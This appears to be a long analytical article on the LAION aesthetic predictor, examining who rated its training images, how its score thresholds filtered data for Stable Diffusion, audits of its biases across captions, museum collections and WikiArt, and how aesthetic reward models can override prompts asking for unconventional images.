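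A group's share of the labels is still only a rough guide to its influence. A linear model with 769 adjustable numbers can't memorise one person's scores for particular pictures, only pick up patterns that hold across many images. The fifty volunteers' preferences would partly cancel out where they disagreed with each other, but a liking for fantasy art that most of them shared would remain. Refitting the predictor without their ratings would test their influence directly, by showing which images move up or down. The ratings are public, but Schuhmann says in the video that he can no longer find some of his code for preparing the training data, so the test could only be approximate.

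### The photographers who supplied most of the labels

Photographers rated the AVA images, which make up 60 percent of the predictor's training images, although critics often describe its raters as a tiny group of AI enthusiasts. In an early example, Caldas Vianna's *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* attributes the taste in such systems to "a very select group of people", most of whom already had an interest in synthetic images. This fits the Discord volunteers and probably the logo raters, but the AVA photographers voted between 2002 and 2012, years before text-to-image generators existed.

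The best information about these voters comes from *Models All The Way Down*, a 2024 investigation by Buschek and Thorp for the research project Knowing Machines. They looked up the 50 most prolific reviewers on the site's public leaderboard, who together had written or cast more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95 percent were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities. Buschek and Thorp conclude that a handful of "esoteric nerds" and a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin had an outsized influence on what image generators treat as attractive.

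The photographers' votes appear to have been less concentrated. Even if all 7.5 million of those reviews were votes on photographs in AVA, they would make up only about 14 percent of AVA's votes. The true share is probably lower, because the leaderboard also counts reviews from after 2012 and reviews of photographs that aren't in AVA. On Discord, the top 50 gave 87 percent of the ratings. The engineer in Wisconsin had some influence on the scores of a great many photographs, but dozens or hundreds of other people also voted on each one.

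Most of the labels came from a large pool of people, but it is reasonable to guess that the raters for all three datasets had similar backgrounds. Taylor and colleagues point out that less than a third of the world's population was online when the dpchallenge votes were cast, and that the site was in English. The available data can't confirm this guess, because the leaderboard covers only the most active reviewers and the other two datasets identify raters only by a user name or number.

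### Whether each dataset had equal weight

In the video, Schuhmann says he thought it best to have "every dataset once in the training data". Taylor and colleagues take this to mean that he gave the three datasets equal weight. Each dataset would then supply a third of what the predictor learned, and a single logo would count almost ten times as much as a contest photograph.

Schuhmann's words fit another reading at least as well, that he included each dataset once and did not repeat the small ones to give them more weight. Every image would then count equally, and AVA, the largest dataset, would dominate. The name of the released model file contains "sac+logos+ava1", which would fit this reading if "ava1" means one copy of AVA, but he does not explain the name.

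| Who set the labels | Every image has equal weight | Every dataset has equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| AVA voters | 60% | 33% |
| All Simulacra volunteers | 34% | 33% |
| The 50 most active of them | 30% | 29% |
| Logo raters | 6% | 33% |

The 50 Discord volunteers have almost the same share under either reading, because their dataset holds about a third of the images, but the weight of the 18 logo raters changes. At most 68 people set over 60 percent of what the predictor learned if Taylor and colleagues are right. The same people set about 36 percent under the plainer reading, and thousands of contest photographs count for more than their ratings. The plainer reading seems more likely, because in the remarks that Taylor and colleagues quote, Schuhmann was talking about copies of datasets and never mentions weights.

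### What an average leaves out

In a blog post, Schuhmann describes the predictor as estimating how people answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The dpchallenge voters judged entries against a contest's theme, so a 6 in one contest did not mean the same as a 6 in another.

Murray and colleagues found that contests on "At Rest", "Despair" and "Fear" were among the lowest-scoring, with averages of about 4.75 to 4.8, while most contest averages clustered around the middle of the scale. Photographers in those contests had been told to depict a gloomy or listless feeling, and voters seem to have marked them down for doing it. The entries could also have been worse photographs, though it would be odd for that to happen so regularly with sad themes. The predictor is trained on the picture and its average score but not the theme. If a bleak photograph scored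 low in a contest about despair, training therefore pushes the predictor to give lower scores to photographs that look like it.

Averaging also hides disagreement. A photograph that everyone rates 5 or 6 gets nearly the same label as one that half the voters love and the other half hate. Murray and colleagues found that, among photographs with the same average, those that split opinion were more likely to be edgy or unconventional in style or subject. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a very large spread of votes. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude.

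Divisive pictures can still score well, so the filter does not simply favor bland ones. Photographs with averages above 6.6 tended to divide voters more than those with middling averages. Voters agreed most in contests with no set theme, which suggests that some of the disagreement elsewhere was about whether an entry fitted the theme rather than about taste.

Better methods were available when Schuhmann built the predictor. In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, Murray and Gordo (2017) trained a model to predict the whole spread of votes for a photograph, arguing that the spread carries more information than the average. A filter based on such a model could keep pictures that some people love. But this would have worked only for AVA, because most of the Simulacra and logo images had a single rater.

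### The published subsets and Stable Diffusion

Schuhmann ran the second version on the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published six overlapping subsets. The table lists them beside the first version's results for English captions, which LAION broke down by whole points.

| Score at least | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | | 1.2 billion |
| 4.75 | | 939 million |
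| 5 | 928 million | 600 million |
| 6 | 326 million | 12 million |
| 6.25 | | 3 million |
| 6.5 | | 625,000 |
| 7 | 55 million | |
| 8 | 3.4 million | |

The two versions use the same ten-point scale, but the same score means something quite different on each. About 15 percent of the English-captioned images scored 6 or more with the first version, but only 0.5 percent of the same images did with the second. The second version probably gives fewer high scores because it was trained mostly on averages of many votes, which are seldom near the ends of the scale. Murray and colleagues found that only 0.23 percent of AVA photographs averaged below 2 or above 8, whereas a single Discord volunteer could easily give a picture a 10.

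This matters because people treat the scores as if they had a fixed meaning. After looking at samples from the first version, LAION concluded that everything above 5 was good enough to train image generators. Schuhmann then gave the second version's subsets to the team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, which used the subset scoring 5 and up to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. That cut-off kept 25 percent of the English-captioned images, but would have kept 43 percent with the first predictor. Schuhmann does not say why the team chose 5 or whether it considered the other subsets.

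Stable Diffusion's cut-off was mild compared with later ones. The 6.5 subset, which keeps roughly one image in 3,800, has become popular with researchers who want a small collection to fine-tune or test a model on, and it is the main subject of Taylor and colleagues' audit.

Buschek and Thorp's account of the subsets differs from Schuhmann's. They call the 600 million images the smallest subset, although LAION published three smaller ones. They also write that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, used this subset to make its output more appealing. Schuhmann names only the Stable Diffusion team. Midjourney may also have used the data, which anyone could download, but his post doesn't show that it did. Finally, they describe the 176,000 Simulacra ratings as the collection's top-scoring images, but the figure includes low ratings as well as high ones. This matters because a model trained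 only on popular pictures would have had no way to learn what its raters disliked.

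## Which images the LAION aesthetic predictor keeps and drops

Of the 1.2 billion images that LAION published with scores of at least 4.5, about 625,000 score 6.5 or higher. To find out what sets these apart, Taylor and colleagues compared captions on either side of the 6.5 cut-off, then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, a user-edited art encyclopedia. They conclude that the predictor reproduces "male", "imperial" and "realist" gazes, or ways of looking, from Western art history. Their counts support some parts of that conclusion better than others.

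### Words in the captions

Websites attach a text description to many of their images, and LAION used these descriptions as captions. Taylor and colleagues searched them for words about gender, sexuality, religion and ethnicity. They measured each word's link to a high score with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a word w and the set H of images that score 6.5 or higher,

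PMI(w, H) = log [ P(w and H) / (P(w) × P(H)) ]

Here P(w) is the share of captions that contain the word, P(H) is the share of images in the high-scoring set, and P(w and H) is the share that meet both conditions. The fraction equals the pass rate of images with that word in the caption, divided by the pass rate of all images, which is about 1 in 1,900. If a word appears in 1.9 million captions, chance alone would put about 1,000 of those images in the high-scoring set. The PMI is 0.69, the natural log of 2, if 2,000 are there, and −0.69 if 500 are there.

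Of all the identity terms, "woman" or "women" had the highest PMI and appeared in the most captions (15,706, or 2.5 percent of the set). Captions that mention men were less likely to pass, as were captions with LGBTQ+ terms. In the whole set, only 102 captions contain "gay" or "gays", 20 contain "lesbian" or its plural, nine "transgender", two "bisexual" and none "non-binary". Captions with Hindu, Buddhist and Christian terms were more likely to pass, and those with Jewish and Muslim terms were less likely. Captions with words for Asian and African people were more likely to pass than those with words for Latino, Caucasian or European people, though Taylor and colleagues point out that captions seldom say when the people in a picture are white.

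"White" and the Latino terms both have a PMI of −0.95, but the high-scoring set has 9,617 captions with "white" and 26 with a Latino term. These figures imply that "white" appears in roughly 36 to 48 million captions in the full pool. The range is wide because Taylor and colleagues do not state which logarithm they used. Most of those captions surely describe shirts, walls and black-and-white photographs rather than people. "Christian" is also ambiguous, since it is a common first name as well as a religion.

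The zero for "non-binary" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the term may be rare in captions. A term with no link to the score would have to appear in about 5,800 captions before the chance of it being absent from the high-scoring set fell below 1 in 20.

Captions are a poor guide to what images show. A search for "women" matches "women's running shoes" but misses a portrait captioned only with the sitter's name. Images on the two sides of the cut-off also come from different websites. Online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts supply much of the 1.2 billion, while more of the high-scoring set comes from sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, 500px and SmugMug. If "men" appears mostly in clothing listings and "women" more often in portrait photography, the gap could arise even if the predictor scored men and women the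 same in similar pictures. Comparing captions within a single website would help settle this.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, restate the finding as a claim about pictures, writing that Taylor and colleagues found higher scores for images of women. Mannering and colleagues' own experiment is a more direct test. They used software to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 celebrity photographs, and scored the 16,000 results. Blond hair, a pointy nose, earrings and arched eyebrows had the strongest positive correlations with the LAION score (0.32 to 0.37), and a moustache had the strongest negative one (−0.31). They see no clear pattern, and attractiveness, the subject of their paper, is not among the top five. The list would fit a mild tilt towards feminine faces, but the correlations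 are modest.

Taylor and colleagues connect the caption results to the male gaze, the idea that Western art shows women in a way meant to please a male viewer. They quote the critic John Berger, who based much of his argument on the European nude. Yet only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings score at least 6.5, compared with 693 of its 14,112 portraits. If the predictor had learned the taste Berger described, more nudes should reach that score.

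The caption comparison also leaves out English-captioned images scoring below 4.5, about half of the total, so it can't show whose pictures had already dropped out. Stable Diffusion's first version trained on images scoring 5 or more, which make up half of the 1.2 billion. At that cut-off, no word could become more than twice as common as it was in the pool. The results at the 6.5 cut-off matter most for people who use that small subset.

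### Pictures and objects at the Metropolitan Museum

The predictor scores 177 of the museum's images, or 0.07 percent, at 6.5 or higher. That is nearly three times the rate for English-captioned images in LAION-5B. The table shows 10 of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Score 6 or higher | Score 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) | 35 |
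| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8%) | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.7%) | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4%) | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (4%) | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 (0.02%) | 0 |
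| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues describe this pattern as an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor ranks the world's art by white, Western taste. As evidence, they note that no African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or West Asian work reaches 6.5. Their list omits Greek and Roman art, which also has no image above 6.5 and has the lowest median of all 19 departments, although no tradition is more central to Western art. European sculpture and decorative arts score about as low as the African, American and Oceanian department, and they have a smaller share of works reaching 6 than Islamic art does.

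Whether a work is a picture or an object explains the table better than whether it is Western. The predictor scores the photograph rather than the work itself, and museums photograph bowls and bronzes to document them. Most of the predictor's training labels came from contest photographs, which were made to be looked at. In a random sample that Taylor and colleagues inspected by eye, half of the 40 images scoring below 5.5 showed inanimate objects, while all 27 scoring 6.5 or more showed landscapes, cities or people. Taylor and colleagues accept that a preference for flat, figurative art may be part of the explanation.

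Japanese art is the other difficulty for their reading. Of the 177 images, 72 are oil paintings and 60 are Japanese woodblock prints. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the images, nearly a third of the total. Taylor and colleagues reply that Western artists have been fascinated by "eastern" aesthetics for centuries, so high scores for Japanese prints also reflect Western taste. That may be true of these prints, but if Western taste explains both why Japanese art does well and why African art does badly, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against their reading.

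Their case has some support within the Asian department. Its 60 passing images appear to be the 60 Japanese prints, which would mean no Chinese, Korean or Indian painting passed. A fairer test would compare flat pictures of similar subjects, such as Persian miniatures, Chinese landscape scrolls and European landscapes. Comparing whole departments doesn't do this, because each one mixes paintings with pots, textiles or armour.

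### Paris streets, Picasso and realism

WikiArt consists mostly of paintings, so it avoids the problem of museum objects. It provides little evidence about non-Western art because most of its artists are Western and worked between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. The rows below overlap because each work has a genre, a style and an artist.

| Works | Images | Score 6.5 or higher | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
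| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 12% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 | 5% |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 | 4% |
| Illustrations | 1,902 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 634 | 6% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 646 | 5% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 97% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 | 99% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 0% |

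A developer who applied the 6.5 cut-off to WikiArt would keep nearly everything by Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, and one picture by Picasso. Cityscapes pass so often because of Cortès and Blanchard, who painted similar scenes. If WikiArt classes all their pictures as cityscapes, about 4 percent of everyone else's cityscapes pass, the same rate as for landscapes.

The low scores for abstract art are the clearest result of the audit. None of the almost 5,000 abstract paintings reaches a score of 6. The raters did not necessarily dislike abstract art, since most of the training labels came from votes on photographs, not on cubist or abstract expressionist paintings.

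Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". That description fits the scores better than "beauty" does, but it has exceptions. Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score than realist ones (5.89 against 5.87). At the Metropolitan Museum, 1.5 percent of European paintings reach 6.5 but only 0.2 percent of photographs, though many of those photographs are old and may have faded. Woodblock prints are another exception, because their outlines and flat colours look nothing like photographs. Dalí painted impossible scenes with an almost photographic finish, yet none of his pictures score above the cut-off. High scores seem to go to conventional views of places and people, whether painted, printed or photographed.

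*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tests the predictor by changing one feature of a picture at a time. Xu took 210 photographs of real faces, made the skin lighter or darker in small steps and scored each version. The original photographs scored close to the highest, and lightening or darkening the skin lowered the score slightly. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin had about the same effect, and blurring the picture lowered the score about six times as much. The effect of skin tone was much smaller on real faces than in an identical test on AI-made faces, and it went in the opposite direction. The test on AI-made faces had suggested a strong preference for darker skin.

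Xu takes this as support for the photorealism reading. But a penalty for blur and tampering seems more like a measure of technical quality, and it does not explain why Impressionism does well. The experiment is more useful on skin tone, which by itself seems to make little difference to the score. Skin lightness is only one of the cues people use to judge race, so the result does not rule out other kinds of racial bias.

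### Whether other raters would have chosen differently

The audit shows which images score well, but not whether the raters' backgrounds are the reason. The predictor works from CLIP embeddings, so some of these patterns could come from CLIP and appear with any group of raters. Refitting the predictor to ratings from a different pool and comparing which images pass would test this directly. Nobody has published such a test, but research on how much taste varies gives some idea of what the result might be.

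For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) asked crowdworkers how much they liked pictures of buildings, using the question Schuhmann gives for LAION's predictor. Offerman found no effect of the raters' region on their ratings. Other ways of asking, based on research in aesthetics, gave no better results. The predictor's scores partly agreed with people's ratings but differed more at the extremes. The samples were small, however, so Offerman could easily have missed a moderate regional difference. Buildings may also divide people less than faces, religious scenes or abstract art.

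A much larger study, *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (Lee, Van Geert and colleagues, 2025), found agreement between countries on some basic preferences. It collected about 400,000 ratings of shapes, lines, colours and sounds from 4,835 people in 10 countries. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two countries put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.84 for rectangles, 0.77 for curved lines and 0.84 for pairs of colours. The agreement on colours was mostly because people nearly everywhere liked blues, and it was weaker on how far apart two paired hues should be (0.46). Japanese participants liked straight lines, which French participants liked least.

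These are averages for whole countries, so they don't show how much individuals disagree. The participants were also internet users who see much of the same global media. Nobody knows how far a shared liking for squares and blue carries over to paintings or photographs, which have subjects and associations.

People disagree a good deal about photographs even within one country. *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023) showed 165 people in the United States pairs of photographs from an existing rated set and asked which they enjoyed more. The new scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the old average ratings. The old averages predicted between 29 and 58 percent of each person's answers, and for 12 people they did worse than random guessing. Age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict whose answers would match.

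That low correlation is partly due to differences in method. The original raters judged the "aesthetic" quality of one picture at a time, whereas the new ones chose which of two pictures they enjoyed more. Each photograph also appeared in only about three comparisons, so the new scores are noisy. It is harder to explain the wide gap between the participants whose preferences the predictor matched best and worst, which appeared even though most participants were recruited through a university mailing list and probably had more in common than the general public.

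Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on rater pools in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*. They used a dataset of photographs scored by 438 raters and one of artworks scored by 578. They left out one group of raters at a time, trained a scorer on everyone else and checked how well it predicted the missing group's average scores. The rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for photographs and from 0.29 to 0.75 for artworks. Education and experience with art or photography made the most difference, and gender made little.

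Chen and colleagues conclude that averaging doesn't remove the raters' subjectivity, which is probably right, but their lowest figures exaggerate the problem. Expert photographers supplied 2 percent of the photograph ratings, and each photograph had about 25 raters, so an "average" expert score usually came from one person. One person's score is much harder to predict than the average of a crowd. The experiment also tests only how well a scorer predicts the ratings of people it wasn't trained on, so it doesn't show how the images kept by two rival scorers would differ.

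Together, these studies suggest that replacing American raters with Japanese or Nigerian ones might change the predictor less than critics expect, while replacing one small group of individuals with another might change it more. For LAION, the risk would then come less from the contest photographs, which many people voted on, than from the AI-made pictures and logos.

### Replacing the single score

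Taylor and colleagues argue that any single, universal score for aesthetic quality will be deeply flawed, and they ask developers to use measures that describe an image instead, such as how photorealistic it is or which visual culture it belongs to. The contest-photograph dataset behind LAION's predictor already had similar labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Taylor and colleagues also point to Hunyuan-DiT, an image generator that Tencent built to handle Chinese visual elements well.

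Descriptive measures would make a filter's purpose easier to see and dispute. Readers would be more likely to ask why a developer "kept the most photorealistic 25 percent" of images than why it "kept the most aesthetic." But the developer would still have to choose which properties to keep and where to set the threshold, so someone's taste would still shape the data. Developers would also need to test the labels, since a descriptive name can easily overstate what a measure captures, as "photorealism" would for the predictor's scores.

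Commercial incentives also work against the idea. Taylor and colleagues observe that companies compete to claim the best model overall, so they have little reason to admit that different models suit different tastes. Taylor and colleagues also don't think that including more people's images always helps. Independent artists are well represented in the high-scoring set, and image generators trained on their work may compete with them. More pictures of women in training data could make it easier to generate sexual images without consent.

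The other proposal is to keep numerical scores but fit them to each person. One reason to do so is Goree and colleagues' finding that one set of averages serves some people far better than others. Chen and colleagues show that personalised scorers can work when they have enough data. A scorer trained on average ratings had a rank correlation with individuals' scores of 0.57 for photographs and 0.38 for artworks. One trained on individual ratings and facts about each rater reached 0.74 and 0.71.

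Those results are for people whose ratings were in the training data. When Chen and colleagues tested personalised scorers on groups they had left out, the correlations fell to between 0.45 and 0.59 for photographs and between 0.11 and 0.57 for artworks. Goree and colleagues instead adapted an existing scorer to each person using 20 answers. Average accuracy stayed about the same, but its spread across people doubled, because predictions improved for some participants and worsened for others. The researchers advise caution about the whole approach, because people differ even in how they interpret a question about enjoyment or beauty.

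Datasets for personalised scorers can also have narrow rater pools. The raters for *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a collection of ratings of art, fashion and landscapes, were almost all from East Asia, and very few had formal training in any of the three subjects. Personalisation can help rank finished images for a particular user, but it is less suited to filtering pretraining data. A developer filters that data once for everyone who will use the model, and still has to decide whose scores count and how to combine them.

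## Aesthetic scorers used to reward and rank image generators

LAION built its predictor to sort its own dataset, but other developers have since run it on different image collections and used it to grade finished image generators. Developers also use newer scorers to train generators to make pictures that score well.

### Filters in newer generators

Developers were still using LAION's predictor three years after its release. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's video generator, calls it "widely adopted" and describes using it for a quick first pass over images. *HyperLoRA* (2025), a paper on a portrait generator, reports keeping only images that scored above 5.5. That threshold would keep somewhere between 0.5 and 25 percent of LAION's own English-captioned images.

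Other reports omit the threshold. *HiDream-I1* (2025), which describes an image generator, mentions only "a specified aesthetic score threshold". *Wan* reports only that the first pass, which also checked for blur, nudity and other problems, removed about half the data. Taylor and colleagues report that companies also run the predictor on internal datasets, and that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data.

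Some large developers have built their own scorers but disclose little about the raters. After the first pass, Wan's developers sorted their data into 100 clusters, had people rate samples from each cluster from 1 to 5, and trained a scorer on the ratings. They then used the top 20 percent of images by predicted score in a later stage of training. The report doesn't say who the raters were or how many took part. *WeLM-Image* (2026), on Tencent's generator for WeChat, describes a scorer based on "human or model judgments" about which of two pictures is better. It identifies neither the people nor the model, and gives no aesthetic cut-off. Together, its filters cut 5 billion images to 0.6 billion. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering for another Alibaba model, including one for image quality.

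In other cases a vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, supplies the ratings. The developers of *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) had one place each image in one of four bands for aesthetics, then used its probability for each band to compute a score from 0 to 100. Suppose the model gives a 60 percent chance to the band from 51 to 75 and 40 percent to the band above. Taking the middle of each band, the image scores

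0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 88 = 73

which is just too low, because the developers kept the top 70 percent of images and the threshold came to about 74. The rule was fairly mild in practice. It removed roughly 3 million of 23 million images from the English source, fewer than the rules against illegible text and poor matches with the prompt.

*LLaDA-Image* (2026) discards images that score below 60 on ArtiMuse, a published aesthetic scorer. *BluePixel* (2026), which describes an image editor, calls hand-tuned thresholds "inherently subjective" and instead has a single model judge aesthetics and four other qualities. This avoids the tuning, but which images stay now depends on that one model's preferences.

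Some developers try to limit the loss of variety. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes looser thresholds early in training and stricter ones later. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also filters with an aesthetic scorer, but aims to keep a mix of realistic, artistic and design images. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that goes further by dropping most filtering. It removes duplicates and AI-made images, but keeps images with flaws such as watermarks and describes the flaws in the captions. Some of its sources had already gone through quality filters, however.

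Human raters still choose some of the images for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller, better collection. For *JoyAI-Image* (2026), annotators followed a written rubric and a target distribution in which 30 to 40 percent of images get a zero. One image in twenty was a test with a known score, and annotators who got fewer than 90 percent of these right had to retrain. This procedure makes ratings consistent, but it also teaches annotators to reproduce the taste of whoever set the known scores.

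Even newer rating datasets can have narrow rater pools. *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) describes a dataset with 15 raters, 12 of them men. All 15 had graduate degrees in computer science and worked on aesthetic scoring.

### From a grade to a training goal

To grade a generator, a developer has it make pictures for a fixed list of prompts and averages the pictures' scores. LAION's predictor is poorly suited to this because its only input is the picture. A beautiful picture of a mountain gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a mountain or a bicycle.

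The scorer also predicts average taste less well than newer methods. *Undertone* (2026) compared the scorer's output with crowd ratings for two sets of photographs and found rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.40. A panel of six general-purpose vision-language models reached 0.84 and 0.61 without training on those ratings.

A score becomes a reward when developers train a generator to raise it. In one common method, the generator makes several pictures for the same prompt and a scorer rates each. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like those that scored above average and less likely to produce pictures like the rest. A reward can push a generator towards pictures unlike anything the raters saw, whereas a filter can only choose among existing pictures.

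Developers usually do this with a reward model, which differs from LAION's predictor in what it learns from. Raters compare pictures made for the same prompt and choose the better one. In the basic version, the model learns a score r(x, p) for picture x and prompt p such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, p) − r(B, p)))

If image A scores two points higher than image B, the model predicts that 88 percent of raters would choose A. Because a reward model takes the prompt as an input, it can in principle give higher scores to images that follow the prompt.

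*HPSv3* (2025) describes one of the newer reward models, for which between 9 and 19 people judged each image, far more than for the AI-made pictures behind LAION's predictor. But HPSv3's developers also selected for agreement. According to Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raters had to match professional artists' choices 80 percent of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs with more than 95 percent confidence among raters. About 89 percent of the raters were between 18 and 40. Unusual tastes would show up in pairs that split opinion, so the selection probably removes some of those tastes along with careless answers.

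This kind of training is widespread. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of all 18 models on a leaderboard of openly available image generators. Ten had some training on human preferences, including Qwen-Image and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. Three had none, and the documentation for the other five was unclear on this point.

### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

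Guo and colleagues argue that training generators towards one general taste narrows artistic expression. To test this, they wrote prompts for images with features that average raters dislike. They started with 300 ordinary image captions and 12 qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, from an existing rating guide. For each caption, they drew two to four qualities at random and had an AI model rewrite the caption to include what the guide counts as bad, such as blur, muddy colours, melted shapes or a feeling of dread. Ten generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

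Seven reward and image-matching models had to pick which of two pictures better fitted the rewritten prompt. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model whose judgments agreed closely with people's. HPSv3 picked correctly only 38 percent of the time, which is below chance. BLIP, an older image-text matching model not trained on preferences, was right 97 percent of the time, so the prompts were not too hard for a model to understand. HPSv3 seems to have given conventional beauty more weight than the prompt.

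The clearest failure among the generators was DanceFlux, a version of the open generator Flux trained with an earlier model in the HPS series as part of its reward. For about 64 percent of the prompts, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fitted no better than the one from the plain caption. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on another reward model, PickScore, did not have a significantly lower success rate than the original, even though it made more conventionally attractive pictures.

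Flux Krea complicates the argument about small rater pools because its developers trained it towards their own team's taste rather than a general standard, yet it followed the unusual prompts better than any other Flux model tested. It also started from a version of Flux with less prior training of this kind, so the comparison can't show whether the team's taste made the difference.

Guo and colleagues ran a narrower test on emotion. They edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to change nothing else, then had the models pick which face matched a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 picked the angry face 19 percent of the time, the fearful one 32 percent and the sad one 44 percent. BLIP's figures were 96, 79 and 95 percent.

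They also used HPSv3 to score real art. It gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while AI-made pictures in a conventionally attractive style often get 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would place them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators. A poster for the same work, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (2026), adds a score of 1.73 for Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*. The poster wrongly describes both famous paintings' scores as negative, though three lesser-known works did score below zero.

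The painting scores are weaker evidence than the prompt tests. HPSv3 was trained to compare pictures made for the same prompt, not to rank works of art, and the paintings and the generated pictures had different prompts.

A test on photographs avoids part of this problem. Guo and colleagues picked 2,928 pictures with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure from the contest collection that supplied most of the LAION predictor's labels. They used a generator to make a clean picture of the same subject for each one, from a prompt that left out the style. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a prompt that specified the style, and rated the clean one 5.9 points higher on average. The photographers presumably chose these effects, so they are hard to dismiss as mistakes.

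### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues found a related preference for attractiveness in ordinary pictures of faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces presented as AI-made, though two in each set were real photographs. The participants then rated how attractive they found each face. Of the two real photographs in a set, they tended to rank higher the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

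These p-values show that the pattern is unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure its size. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced their ratings.

To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate 10,000 tournaments between real and AI-made faces, scored with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. When the AI-made faces were much more attractive, they finished 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two of every three contests. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 Elo points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the average gap in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. The researchers also chose match-ups that would bring out the effect, so the simulation shows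 that a leaderboard could be skewed, but not that any real generator has moved up a ranking this way.

Reward models show the same preference. The table compares their performance on Guo and colleagues' unusual prompts with the correlation Mannering and colleagues found when they edited faces to look more or less attractive.

| Reward model | Picked the picture that fitted the unusual prompt | Correlation between score and attractiveness |
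|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 85% | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.30 |
| MPS | 71% | 0.49 |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.52 |

PickScore usually recognised the picture that fitted an unusual prompt, but it strongly favoured attractive faces. ImageReward's scores had the weakest link with attractiveness, perhaps because its raters were told to judge fidelity and match with the prompt rather than personal taste.

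Editing a face can change more than one feature, so real photographs are a useful check. For those, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, which accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in scores. The preference seems to come from the human comparisons used to train the reward models rather than from CLIP, because LAION's predictor uses CLIP, as several of the reward models do, but doesn't give attractive faces higher scores.

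Some of the bias is easy to remove afterwards. Mannering and colleagues estimated each face's attractiveness with a classifier and adjusted the reward score to cancel its effect. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between estimated attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09.

### Whether users can override the default

One defence of aesthetic training is that most people want attractive pictures and anyone who wants something else can ask for it. The first claim has some support, since Mannering and colleagues' participants favoured attractive faces, and someone who types only "a portrait" may well be happy with a flattering one.

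A reward model can steer an image generator away from a prompt it would otherwise follow. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted the random noise it starts from to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. The faces' average attractiveness, as estimated by the researchers' classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

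But an image generator can make attractive pictures by default and still follow the prompt, as Google's Nano Banana does. In Guo and colleagues' test, its average HPSv3 score fell from 12.1 for ordinary captions to 2.7 for the unusual prompts, as it should when a user asks for an ugly picture. DanceFlux's score fell only from 13.9 to 12.8.

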